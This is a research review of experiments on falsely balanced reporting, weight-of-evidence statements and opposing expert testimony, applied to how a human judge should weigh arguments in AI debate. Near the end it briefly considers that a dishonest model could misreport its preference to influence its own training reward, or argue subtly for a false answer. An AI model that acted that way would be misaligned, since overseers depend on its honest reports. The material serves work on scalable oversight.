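A second paper by the same authors, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), adds a measure of intended behaviour. In this study, 320 undergraduates each read one of the same four kinds of article. Those who read the balanced one were less certain that vaccines are safe, thought experts were less certain, and were less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. Most undergraduates are years away from this decision, so their answers are weak evidence of what they will do.

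Neither experiment isolates the effect of equal space. The balanced article included claims for a link that the article arguing against one left out, and those claims might have made readers less certain even if they had appeared only in a single paragraph near the end. Readers also had no count of how many experts held each view. A student who knows little about vaccines and reads that researchers disagree has some reason to become less sure. The experiments therefore show that balanced articles can mislead people, but not that the readers reasoned badly.

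Corbett and Durfee (2004), in *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science*, ran an earlier experiment that is an imperfect test of false balance. They gave 209 students at the University of Utah a news story about a new finding that part of the Antarctic ice sheet was thickening, which seemed to cast doubt on global warming. One version of the story added "controversy", scientists who criticised the finding. Another added "context", a paragraph explaining that earlier studies had found the ice to be thinning. A third added both.

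Students rated how certain the story made global warming appear, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 2.7 for the plain story, 3.1 with controversy, 3.7 with both additions and 4.1 with context alone. Corbett and Durfee write in their discussion that controversy reduced certainty, but it did so only compared with context alone. The controversial version scored slightly higher than the plain one, although the difference was not significant. That makes sense, because the critics in this story were defending the mainstream view. Students were also rating what the article conveyed, so the ratings don't measure what they themselves believed.

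### Which outcomes move

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) provides the clearest comparison of outcomes. Its sample of 714 people roughly matched the American population. One group of 145 read a mock news article in which mainstream scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and contrarian scientists then rejected it. A control group of 142 did not read the article, and the remaining participants read a corrective message before the article. Dividing the fall in each outcome by the standard deviation puts the outcomes on a common scale.

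| Outcome | No article | Balanced article | Fall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus among scientists (%) | 68.9 | 63.5 | 0.24 |
| Own acceptance of human-caused warming | 3.40 | 3.25 | 0.17 |
| Share of climate trends attributed to people (%) | 50.7 | 47.0 | 0.14 |
| Support for climate policies | 3.55 | 3.50 | 0.06 |

Only the fall in perceived consensus was statistically significant, and barely so. It was larger among supporters of free markets. Even people who had not read the article put the consensus at 69%, 28 points below the true figure of about 97%. Reading the article lowered the estimate by another 5 points.

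The experiment is too small to show that balanced articles change what people think about experts but not what they think about the climate. With about 140 people in each group, it would fail to detect a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations more than half the time, and the gap between 0.24 and 0.17 could easily be due to chance. The effect on readers' own beliefs may be zero or nearly as large as the effect on perceived consensus.

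*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) collected 48 papers that reported 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants. Most of the harmful effects came from experiments that portrayed disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence. In the review's summary table, ten papers, including Koehler's, found that portrayed disagreement made experts seem less certain. Of the nine besides Koehler's, seven also measured readers' own beliefs or certainty, and the table lists a significant fall in only three. There is even less evidence on intentions. Besides Dixon and Clarke's experiment, the table lists only one, with 120 students, in which portrayed disagreement clearly lowered intentions.

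The review counts significant results rather than averaging effect sizes, so it can't show how much smaller the effect on belief is. Gustafson and Rice also warn that many of the samples were very small and that journals may have favoured positive findings. Their table contains an exception to their statement that portrayed disagreement never had a positive effect. In a 2006 experiment with 639 students, disagreement about the risks of electromagnetic fields improved readers' impression of the state of scientific knowledge.

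Several of the experiments that Gustafson and Rice reviewed found no overall effect. Retzbach and Maier (2015) told some of their 945 participants about both the benefits and the harms of nanotechnology, and this changed neither belief nor trust. In their own 2019 experiment with 2,214 participants, Gustafson and Rice found that portraying disagreement had some harmful effects when the subject was climate change, but none when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery.

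An average can also hide large changes in opposite directions. Nan and Daily (2015) showed 338 students a portrayal of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety. Students who already supported vaccines became more favourable towards them, and those who opposed vaccines became less favourable. This polarisation is the opposite of the pull towards the middle that false balance should produce. It is less likely in judges who start without an opinion, as most judges in debate experiments do.

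### Does hearing a claim make it seem truer?

A balanced article shows readers that a position has defenders, but it also presents the defenders' claims. If exposure to those claims causes the harm, giving both sides equal space may contribute little to it.

*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) found some support for this in three experiments on climate change. Participants saw contrarian views either alone or alongside the scientific consensus view. *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (Northwestern University, 2021) gives "climate change is not a problem" as an example of a contrarian view. Perceived consensus fell even when participants saw both views, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. If readers were simply inferring from a quoted dissenter that experts are split, a dissenter with no expertise should have had much less effect.

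In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp also says that people who saw both sides seemed less likely to think climate change was worth worrying about. He suggests that familiarity plays a part, because people tend to believe things they can easily recall.

An experiment that tracked people's beliefs over time also suggests that the content of sceptical claims matters. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* reports a four-wave study of Americans, with 2,898 participants in the last wave. News about climate science made their beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, but both effects faded. Sceptical opinion pieces weakened the effects further, whereas coverage of the conflict between political parties did not. Seeing two sides disagree was therefore not enough to undo what people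 had learned, although a disagreement between politicians is much weaker evidence about the science than one between scientists.

What Rapp describes is known in psychology as the illusory truth effect. People rate a claim as truer if they have met it before, apparently because it is easier to take in the second time. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this applies to claims that people have reason to reject. In two experiments, Americans recruited online saw claims for eight seconds each, some consistent with climate science, some with climate scepticism, and some about the weather. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, they rated the truth of these claims and an equal number of new ones from 1 to 6. The main analysis covered the 47 people in the first experiment and the 110 in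 the second who accepted climate science.

| Average truth rating | New claims | Repeated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, claims that fit climate science | 3.57 | 4.32 |
| Experiment 1, sceptical claims | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| Experiment 2, claims that fit climate science | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| Experiment 2, sceptical claims | 3.18 | 3.78 |

A single earlier exposure raised belief in the sceptical claims by 0.42 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second. Belief rose even among the participants most alarmed about climate change. Jiang and colleagues discuss this effect as a danger of balanced reporting. It could explain part of the damage that experimenters find when they compare a balanced article with no article, or with one that leaves out the weaker side.

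Repetition helped both sides, however, so it cannot explain a narrowing of the gap between them. In the first experiment, the scientific claims had an advantage of 0.69 points when they were new and 0.95 when they were repeated. In the second, the advantage was 0.52 and 0.78. These increases were not statistically significant, but the gap did not narrow in either experiment. Repetition also can't account for Koehler's main result, because his readers were judging how far a panel of economists agreed, with the percentages still on the screen, rather than whether a claim they had met before was true.

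In a debate, both sides repeat themselves, and the judge has to divide her credence between their answers, so the boosts that the two answers get from repetition should largely cancel out. Repetition would be a problem mainly if one debater restated its answer much more often than the other, which experimenters could check by counting the restatements.

### How reading an article differs from judging a debate

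The people quoted in these experiments hardly ever answer each other. Koehler's two economists commented on the carbon tax separately, and neither addressed the other's point. In the article that Cook and colleagues used, the contrarians rejected the mainstream view and the mainstream scientists did not get to reply.

A reader also can't ask an article why only 2% of economists oppose a carbon tax, or whether the contrarian has published any climate research. A judge in Michael and colleagues' experiment could put such questions to both debaters and notice which of them avoided answering. So a format that confuses readers might still give a persistent judge the information she needs.

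Most people have heard of climate change and vaccines before they take part in these experiments, which measure how far an article moves them from what they already think. A debate judge who starts at 50%, however, would err by moving too little, and experiments on news articles seldom have a correct answer to show how far a reader should have moved. Koehler's experiment has one, but only for the panel's opinions.

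Readers also don't have to reach a verdict. Koehler paid his economics participants 25 cents whatever they answered, and they could choose the middle of the scale without penalty. The judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues earned a score that depended on their credence in the correct answer, so they had a reason to keep working until they could tell which side was right. A reader could choose a rating near the middle because they gave the weaker side too much credit or because they had stopped paying attention, and most of these experiments can't show which.

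## Experiments on telling audiences where the evidence lies

A journalist can quote both sides of a dispute and also tell readers which side most experts take. Experiments suggest that this usually gives people a more accurate idea of what experts think. It seems to have less effect on what people themselves believe, which is closer to what the judge of an AI debate has to report.

### Dunwoody's proposal

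Sharon Dunwoody, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, set out the idea of telling audiences where the evidence lies in *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, published in Nieman Reports in 2005. She has some sympathy for reporters who rely on balance, but thinks audiences misread the result. The reporter means that the truth is somewhere in the story, but readers conclude that "no one knows what's true."

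Dunwoody's solution is for reporters to find out what most experts think, which is easier than working out who is right. Only an oceanographer can judge whether the Atlantic currents that help keep Europe warm could collapse, but a reporter can ask oceanographers and learn what most of them think. Her example is a 2005 article on this subject by Richard Kerr in the journal *Science*. Kerr included scientists who still saw a collapse as a major concern, but made clear that most experts thought it less likely than other possible catastrophes.

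A reporter can tell readers where the evidence lies without leaving out the minority view or declaring a winner. It can be true today that most oceanographers doubt the currents will collapse, even if the currents collapse later. Dunwoody expects readers to react badly if a reporter declares one position truer than another, and adds in *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism* (2014) that following the weight of evidence avoids bias. That seems a little optimistic, since someone still has to decide who counts as an expert.

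### Tests against two-sided coverage

The most encouraging result comes from Imundo and Rapp's experiments on climate change. Among participants who read a weight-of-evidence statement after the contrarian claims, neither perceived consensus nor personal belief in climate change fell, and some ratings rose. The statement therefore removed the damage in these experiments, although a summary by Northwestern University describes the effects only as weaker. Rapp's explanation, in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder* (2022), is that people who are reminded of the consensus "take that up and they use it." A debate judge who has never heard of the question has no consensus to be reminded of, so she would have to trust the statement the first time she read it.

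In *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* (2016), Kohl, Kim and colleagues, including Dunwoody, tested whether showing audiences how expert opinion is divided between two conflicting claims reduces the uncertainty that the conflict creates. They concluded that it can remove some of that uncertainty.

The evidence on vaccines is harder to interpret. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, count a 2015 experiment by Clarke, McKeever and colleagues among the promising results. In that experiment, 181 people read news articles about vaccines and autism, some of which stated that studies had found no link and that scientists agreed there was none. People became more certain about the issue whether or not their article included this statement, so the statement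 can't explain the whole rise. Those who read it did find the scientific evidence clearer, and people who found the evidence clearer were more certain and viewed vaccines more favourably. The statement may therefore have reduced the damage indirectly, but only the first step, from reading the statement to finding the evidence clearer, was randomised.

Schmid and colleagues then tried two other methods. They told German university students about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it. The students stated their attitudes before and after watching a mock television discussion in which a vaccine denier attacked the vaccine's safety and the health authorities' honesty. Some saw three advocates of vaccination facing three deniers, and others saw five advocates facing one. In the second and third experiments, half the students also read a warning before the discussion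 that explained how false balance works.

Outnumbering the deniers with advocates did not help reliably. In the first experiment, with 101 students, it seemed to help a little when an advocate answered the denier, but the second, with 390 students, did not repeat this result. Only one person per side spoke in those experiments. In the third, with 396 students, everyone spoke, with the same arguments divided among the speakers, but the extra advocates still made no difference. About 80% of the students could recall exactly how many there were, so the students had noticed them.

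The warning worked better. The table shows the share of the variation in students' changes of mind that each method explained, after accounting for the experiment's other factors.

| Outcome | Warning, experiment 2 | Warning, experiment 3 | Outnumbering, experiment 2 | Outnumbering, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the vaccine | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 3.7% | 1.8% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |
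| Confidence in the vaccine and authorities | 2.7% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

All the effects of the warning were statistically significant except the one on attitudes in experiment 3. None of the effects of outnumbering were significant. The warning reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

Schmid and colleagues call the warning a weight-of-evidence strategy, but it did not tell students which side the evidence supported, or even whether the coming discussion would be falsely balanced. Students had to work that out for themselves, which Schmid and colleagues think may explain why the effect was small. The students did have some guidance, because they had already read that vaccination was recommended.

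It is less clear why outnumbering failed when statements about expert agreement often work. Perhaps five to one is too small a majority. The advocates also all worked for the same agency, so students may have treated them as a single source. Schmid and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Harkins and Petty in which several sources were more persuasive than one only if they were independent. But they also cite a 2019 study by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which a majority of four to one was enough to raise confidence, and repeated statements were more persuasive even when they all came from the same original source. Viewers may also see a guest list as the producer's choice, which tells them little about what the profession thinks.

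### Why exact counts did not protect Koehler's readers

Koehler's readers saw exactly how many experts took each side, yet two opposing comments still lowered their ratings of expert agreement. Koehler compared a count alone with a count plus comments, so this result doesn't show that weight-of-evidence reporting fails. To test whether a statement about the weight of evidence helps, researchers compare a two-sided report that includes the statement with one that doesn't. None of Koehler's groups saw the comments without the count, so his results can't show how much the count helped.

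Both findings can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Readers might estimate expert agreement at 50% after seeing only the comments, 85% after seeing both the comments and the count, and 90% after seeing only the count. Adding the count to the comments would then raise their estimate by 35 points, while adding the comments to the count would lower it by 5 points.

Imundo and Rapp found no remaining loss, which is harder to reconcile with Koehler's result. The most likely explanation is that most people begin by underestimating the consensus, as Cook and colleagues' participants did. A statement of where the evidence lies can raise their estimates above where they started, even if the contrarian claims still reduce the gain. Koehler's comparison group had just seen the correct percentages, so his other readers' estimates had no room to rise above that group's.

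Drawing on Koehler, BaerbelW and Cook (2022) write in *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates* that too much information can overwhelm people, and recommend a simple summary of expert agreement, ideally a visual one. Koehler's experiments support only part of this. His readers did best with a table and no comments, but leaving out the comments drops one of the two things Dunwoody wanted to keep. Koehler did not test whether a simpler summary would have protected people who read the same comments. He cites a 2015 experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which figures on expert opinion did more to offset false balance when accompanied by a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority.

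Koehler considered four explanations for his result but had evidence on only one, that uninformative comments dilute the effect of informative figures. He thought this explanation less likely because two typical comments, which did not conflict, had not done the same harm as two extreme ones. This evidence is weak because the difference between typical and extreme comments was not statistically significant.

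His other three explanations remain open:

- Readers may not discount a comment enough for the way someone selected it. Koehler's example is an experiment in which people saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They knew that he was unusually cruel, but still generalised from him to other guards.
- Two opposing comments may make readers think of the experts as two camps and drift towards an even split.
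- The sight of a conflict may make readers less sure of everything to do with the topic.

Koehler suggests testing the idea of two camps by showing comments in proportion to the number of experts behind them. Schmid and colleagues came close to this with a discussion between five advocates and one denier, but it didn't help. Koehler also suggests testing whether conflict itself unsettles readers by telling them that the journalist chose the comments because they disagree. A similar warning helped Schmid's students. Neither comparison is decisive, because the students were rating a vaccine and Koehler's readers were rating how far experts agreed.

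### Timing, wording and numbers

The experiments don't clearly show that a statement about where the evidence lies has to come first or last. Imundo and Rapp put theirs after the contrarian claims, Schmid and colleagues gave their warning beforehand, and both helped. Koehler varied the order directly, and putting the table before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement. But readers saw everything on one screen and could look back, so this was a weak test. The order shouldn't matter to a judge who follows Bayes' rule, though a real judge might form an opinion early and then resist a statement that contradicts it.

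The statement doesn't have to be prominent either. In *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) adapted a real news story about climate change making beer more expensive. For some of their 1,048 participants, they added two sentences about the scientific consensus just before the final paragraph. This raised perceived consensus about as much as a bare statement that 97% of climate scientists agree. However, the story quoted no climate sceptics, so the study didn't test whether the sentences would work alongside opposing views.

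Small changes in wording seem to matter little as long as the message is the same. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015) compared a descriptive message, a prescriptive one and a combination of the two. Average estimates of scientific agreement were 88.6%, 90.6% and 90.3%. Wording seems to matter more when it changes how settled the science appears. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped presenting the lack of a link between vaccines and autism as a scientific consensus and began to stress uncertainty. University of Copenhagen (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans saw different versions of the CDC's information. The researchers concluded that even subtle changes like these can significantly affect how the public sees vaccines and the authorities.

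Koehler's experiments show that exact figures do not fully protect audiences from false balance. In a 2015 study by Kortenkamp and Basten, which Koehler cites, describing one expert as "one of the few who disagrees" did not fully correct the effect either. The two studies used different subjects and measures, so we can't tell from them whether figures or words work better. A number does have a practical advantage for a judge, because she can combine it with other evidence.

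### Perceived consensus and belief

Telling people what experts agree on usually changes what they think experts believe. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) compared 3,488 people who read a standard consensus message with 3,512 who did not. The message raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations.

Consensus messages change people's own beliefs less than their perception of the consensus. A meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food found that a single message raised perceived consensus by an average of 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. Rode and colleagues found no effect on other climate attitudes in their main experiment, although an earlier pilot with 472 students had found some. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between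 the perception* (2024) reports that messages raised perceived consensus by about 10 percentage points, but finds no causal evidence that a change in this perception affects support for vaccination.

The 2015 comparison of vaccine messages is an exception. Average belief in a link between vaccines and autism was 2.15 among people who had read a message and 3.07 among those who had not, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. But the group without a message had only 43 people, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

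Part of the gap between the two outcomes is unsurprising, because someone who has just read that 97% of climate scientists agree can repeat the figure to a researcher without changing her own mind about the climate. A debate judge states her credence in an answer, so the smaller effect on belief is the more relevant one. That effect may be larger for a judge who has no prior opinion.

### What would play the same role in an AI debate

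For the same remedy to work in an AI debate, the judge would need to know which answer has better support and how far to trust the source of that information. The debaters can't tell her this, because each will claim that the evidence favours the answer it has to defend.

One way to find out where the evidence lies is to use the model itself. Before the debate, the developer could ask a copy of the model to choose between the answers without assigning it a side. Letting the debaters choose their own sides would reveal much the same thing. The judge also needs to know how accurate the model has been on similar questions. That record is enough on its own when a single adviser argues for the answer it would choose, but it can't help a judge decide between two copies of the same model on its own, because both have the same record.

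Suppose the model prefers A and has been right on 80% of similar questions. That gives odds of 4 to 1 on A. If the judge then decides that the debate favours B by 3 to 2, the combined odds are 8 to 3 on A, a credence of about 73%. Multiplying the odds is correct only if the debate adds something that the model's preference did not already reflect. If the model had considered the same arguments before it chose A, the judge would count them twice.

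Relying on the model's preference has two further problems. A judge who always follows it will be right 80% of the time but will miss all of the model's mistakes, which the debate is supposed to catch. And if her verdict becomes a training reward, the model partly determines its own reward. It will be rewarded for preferences that are sincere but wrong, and a dishonest model could misreport its preference. Using the preference of a separate model that is not in training would help with the dishonesty, though the two models might still share errors.

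A count of independent sources would be closer to what Koehler's readers had. Suppose four sources support A and one supports B, and each source is right 70% of the time. If they are independent, one of the four cancels the one for B, and the other three give odds of (7/3)³, or nearly 13 to 1, on A. If all four took their view from a single original, the count is one against one and the odds are even. Copies of one model may share an origin in this way, and so may different models that learned from the same texts.

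Judges may not make this correction unaided, given what Yousif, Aboody and Keil found about repeated statements. Someone would need to trace the sources and remove duplicates before the judge sees the total. Schmid and colleagues' results also suggest telling the judge the total directly. Adding debaters to the stronger side and hoping she draws the right conclusion might have no effect.

### When nobody knows the weight of evidence

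The researchers already knew that every successful statement in these experiments was true. A false statement might move people just as effectively. But developers most want to use debate on questions that no person can answer reliably, such as whether a new piece of AI-written research is sound. Such a question may have no experts to poll and no independent literature to count.

A record of past accuracy doesn't solve this, because it covers only questions whose answers people could check, which are probably the easier ones. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the questions people can check but only 60% of those they can't. A judge who trusts the record and reports 0.95 on a question they can't check adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to her expected Brier score. If she ignores the record and stays at 0.50, she adds only 0.01, so false balance would do much less harm on that question than trusting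 the record.

Institutions that people normally trust can't always tell a judge where the evidence lies, as the CDC's change of message shows. A more modest approach is to tell her the weight of evidence on only parts of a question. Perhaps nobody knows whether a new drug target will work, but specialists may agree that one of the laboratory methods cited in its favour is unreliable. The judge could use that agreement without anyone telling her the final answer.

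A developer could give a general warning about false balance before any debate, because doing so doesn't require knowing the answer. But Schmid's students had a medical recommendation to rely on, while a judge who starts at 50% has only the arguments. A reminder that equal space doesn't mean equal support might make her more willing to move from 50% toward the stronger case. If she mistakes the more fluent case for the stronger one, the reminder would make her more confident in the wrong answer.

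## Experiments in which the opponents answer each other: public discussions and trials

If a false position gains credibility because nobody challenges it, a reply should reduce that credibility. Psychologists have tested this with discussions between science deniers and advocates of the scientific view, and with mock trials in which experts disagree. In the discussions, a reply undid most of the denier's influence on the audience. In several of the trials, a second expert made jurors doubt both experts without helping them see whose evidence was better.

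### Answering a science denier

Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, ran six experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Five were about a vaccine against dysomeria, the invented disease that Schmid's later television experiments also used, and one was about climate change. Participants said how likely they were to get vaccinated, or to act against climate change, before and after they heard or read an interview with a denier. Chance determined what followed the denier's claims:

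- **No answer.** The advocate was absent.
- **Facts.** An advocate gave evidence for the scientific position, such as the vaccine's safety record.
- **Technique.** An advocate explained the denier's rhetorical trick. When the denier demanded a vaccine that was 100% safe, for example, the advocate called this an "impossible expectation", since no medical product can meet it.
- **Both.** An advocate did both of these things.

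The table shows the average change in intention on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Participants | No answer | Facts | Technique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, vaccine | 112 | −19.9 | −9.0 | −7.6 | −5.6 |
| 2, vaccine | 164 | −17.0 | −11.8 | −7.0 | −0.7 |
| 3, vaccine | 201 | −15.5 | −2.8 | −10.6 | −4.2 |
| 4, vaccine | 227 | −12.1 | −4.4 | −5.7 | −3.0 |
| 5, climate | 148 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
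| 6, vaccine | 921 | −13.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 | −2.6 |

In the largest experiment, about a fifth of the damage to intentions remained whichever reply people heard. Similarly, attitudes to the vaccine fell by 14.8 points without a reply and by 3.2 to 4.7 points with one. Results varied more in the smaller vaccine experiments, where between 4% and 28% of the damage to intentions remained after the combined reply. The climate denier lowered attitudes a little but not intentions, so there was no damage to intentions for a reply to repair.

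Across all six experiments, giving the facts and exposing the technique each reduced the damage to intentions by about 0.3 standard deviations. Doing both was not clearly better than doing either alone. When Schmid and colleagues later moved the discussion to a mock television programme, a reply again reduced the damage, although the effect on intentions in their first experiment was only marginally significant.

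We can't be sure that the last two or three points of damage reflect undue credit for the denier. Every participant heard a denier, so we don't know how much answers would have drifted if people had answered the same questions twice without hearing one.

It is also unclear whether the advocates helped by refuting the denier. Those who gave the facts, which mainly supported their own side, did about as well as those who exposed the trick in the denier's reasoning. In the first two experiments, exposing the trick protected people's intentions but did not measurably change how persuasive or strong they found the denier's arguments. People may have benefited from hearing a competent opponent without seeing what was wrong with the denier's case. If so, a judge could resist a false argument in one debate and still fail to recognise the same flaw in the next.

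These discussions were also easier for the truthful side than an AI debate would be. The denier spoke first and never got to answer the advocate's criticism. The researchers had scripted him to use well-known fallacies, and the advocate had a prepared reply to them. A capable AI model defending a false answer could choose a subtler argument and then dispute criticism of it.

### Two experts in front of a jury

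American courts rely on opposition for much the same reason as AI debate does. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. It also reasoned that cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions would protect jurors from any that got through. The psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews three decades of research on these safeguards, much of it her own, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

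In a 2008 experiment, Kovera and Lora Levett gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which the defence expert relied on either a sound study or a flawed one. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard testimony, or an expert who addressed the methods of the defence's study. Jurors gave more guilty verdicts whenever the prosecution had an expert, regardless of whether the defence's study was sound or whether the prosecution's expert discussed its methods. If opposition had taught jurors to recognise bad science, the prosecution's expert should have hurt the defence mainly when its study was flawed. Jurors instead became sceptical of all the expert testimony.

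According to Kovera, the second expert made jurors question whether scientists generally accepted the research, which led them to doubt both experts. Koehler's readers made a similar mistake when they rated agreement among economists lower after reading two opposing comments. The mistake is easier to excuse in a trial because nobody gives jurors a count of the experts.

*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) describes three experiments, whose materials included a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all the experts without making them more sensitive to the quality of the research. Levett also tried to correct for the effects of jurors' attitudes and of the way experts present their credentials. She thought these changes might help but needed more testing.

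### Why general doubt is a form of compression

A juror who doubts both experts can rely on the rest of the evidence, which in the 2008 experiment apparently left more jurors favouring a conviction. The judge of an AI debate usually has no other evidence and starts near 50%. If she discounts everything both debaters tell her, she ends up near 50% again, which is compression whenever the arguments justified moving further from 50%.

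An invented example shows how general doubt differs from learning to spot bad evidence. Suppose a sound study should multiply the odds of innocence by 4, while a flawed one should leave them unchanged. Jurors who hear only the defence expert can't tell the studies apart and multiply the odds by 4 in both cases. Starting from even odds, they reach the following probabilities of innocence:

| What jurors hear or learn | Sound study | Flawed study | Average |
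|---|---|---|---|
| Defence expert only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| An opponent teaches them to spot the flaw | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| An opponent makes them doubt both experts | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The doubtful jurors have halved the effect of the testimony in both cases, treating it as if it multiplied the odds by 2. They now give the sound study too little credit and still give the flawed one too much. The jurors who learned something and those who merely became doubtful have almost the same averages, so an experiment can tell the groups apart only if it varies the quality of the study.

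In a mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants, a prosecution witness gave invalid testimony about hair comparison. Jurors returned more not-guilty verdicts when a defence expert challenged it, and the researchers concluded that opposing experts may be an effective safeguard. But jurors who had become more doubtful of all expert testimony would also have returned more not-guilty verdicts. To show that jurors had learned to judge the evidence, the experiment would also have needed a version with valid testimony.

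General doubt can be reasonable, because a juror who can't follow either expert has no good reason to trust one more than the other. She needs help understanding the evidence more than encouragement to be confident.

### What helped jurors find the flaw

The Association for Psychological Science article describes one kind of opposing expert who did help jurors judge the research. In a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, the expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors a study's flaws and explain why they undermined its conclusions. This suggests that jurors can sometimes use a criticism if someone explains very plainly how the flaw affects the conclusion.

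Cross-examination also helped with only some flaws. A scientifically informed lawyer could help jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group, but similar questioning did not help them with a study that failed to measure what it was supposed to, or with a psychological test that gave unreliable results. A missing control group is probably easier to explain than the other two flaws, so a judge may get less help from an opponent on the questions where she needs it most.

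In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) tested cross-examination in a trial with experts on both sides. A worker claimed that exposure to industrial chemicals had given him colon cancer. One expert presented a study that linked the chemicals to cancer in rats, and the other presented a study that found no link. One study had a control group, a realistic method of exposing the rats, and peer review, while the other had none of these. Salerno and colleagues varied which side had the strong study and which actor played each expert, so a general preference for one side or one actor could not explain the results.

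The 192 students formed 32 juries of six. Every jury heard lawyers question the experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weak study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after they discussed the case.

| Average credibility | Strong expert, before | Strong expert, after | Weak expert, before | Weak expert, after |
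|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard about the flaws | 4.52 | 5.07 | 4.45 | 3.52 |
| Did not hear about them | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.36 |

Jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally before the discussion. Discussion then raised the strong expert's credibility and lowered the weak expert's, rather than making jurors doubt both. The judge of an AI debate normally decides alone, so the ratings from before the discussion are the better guide to what she might do.

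The jurors' verdicts before discussion were a little more encouraging. On a scale from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one), jurors who had heard about the flaws averaged 16.3, and those who had not averaged 15.3. Both averages are well above the midpoint of 11.5, so hearing opposing experts had not left the average juror undecided. But every jury heard two experts, so the experiment can't show whether jurors would have done better with one.

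Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the strong study supported. The others chose the wrong verdict or failed to agree. This result is hard to reconcile with the individual ratings, which still favoured the right verdict after discussion. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what helps jurors than of how often they reach the right verdict.

### Rival advocates or a neutral investigator

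Lawyers call a system adversarial if the parties gather and present the evidence, and inquisitorial if a neutral official investigates. AI debate is adversarial. Asking a copy of the model to examine the evidence without assigning it a side would be closer to an inquisitorial system.

Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compared the two systems in a model where the parties report whatever serves their interests. The adversarial system was strictly better, even if an arbitrator investigating alone was on average as well informed as the two parties.

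Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used experimental cases in which the decisive facts never came out to test Shin's hypothesis that the two systems respond to missing facts in predictably different ways. The responses may differ partly because a party's silence can be informative. Suppose A could produce a certain document in 80% of the cases in which he was right and in none of those in which he was wrong. If he doesn't produce it, even odds become 5 to 1 against him. A neutral investigator who fails to find the document learns less if she was less likely than A to find it.

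In Kobayashi and Froeb's (2000) *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, neither the adversarial nor the inquisitorial system is always better. Their adversarial judge decides by the difference between the most favourable pieces of evidence that each party produces. Their inquisitor averages a sample of evidence. The parties have better information, but the inquisitor is neutral.

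In a hypothetical set of 100 studies, each has a score from 0 (entirely for B) to 100 (entirely for A). Ninety studies score 80 and ten score 20, so the average is 74. If each party presents its best study, the judge sees an 80 and a 20. If she settles halfway between them, at 50, her conclusion is falsely balanced even though both parties reported their studies accurately.

But if the scores are spread evenly from 48 to 100, the average is still 74, which is also the midpoint between the two most extreme studies, so the adversarial judge gets the right answer from only two studies. She still depends on both parties searching equally well. If the lowest score B's advocate finds is 60, the midpoint rises to 80.

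A reply could prevent the error in the lopsided case, because A can tell the judge that there are ninety studies like his and only ten like B's. The reply would help only if the judge could check the claim or B had to concede it. Otherwise B could dispute the count, and the judge would have to resolve that disagreement too.

Competition between human experts has also had mixed results in experiments. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) found that competition led experts to tell the truth often enough for jurors to improve their decisions, although game theory had predicted otherwise. However, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that competing testimony alone did not make unsophisticated people decide as well as sophisticated ones. A judge can therefore learn from two competing experts but still learn much less than a better judge would.

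### How closely these settings match an AI debate

Two copies of the same AI model are about equally capable, so the closest match to a debate between them is the trial experiment by Salerno and colleagues, in which the experts had similar credentials and only the quality of their studies differed. In most real disputes, the opponents are less evenly matched. The court experiments also suggest that the judge's skill matters as much as the debaters'. In an experiment from 2000 that Kovera describes, even professional judges were no more willing to admit a sound study as evidence than a flawed one.

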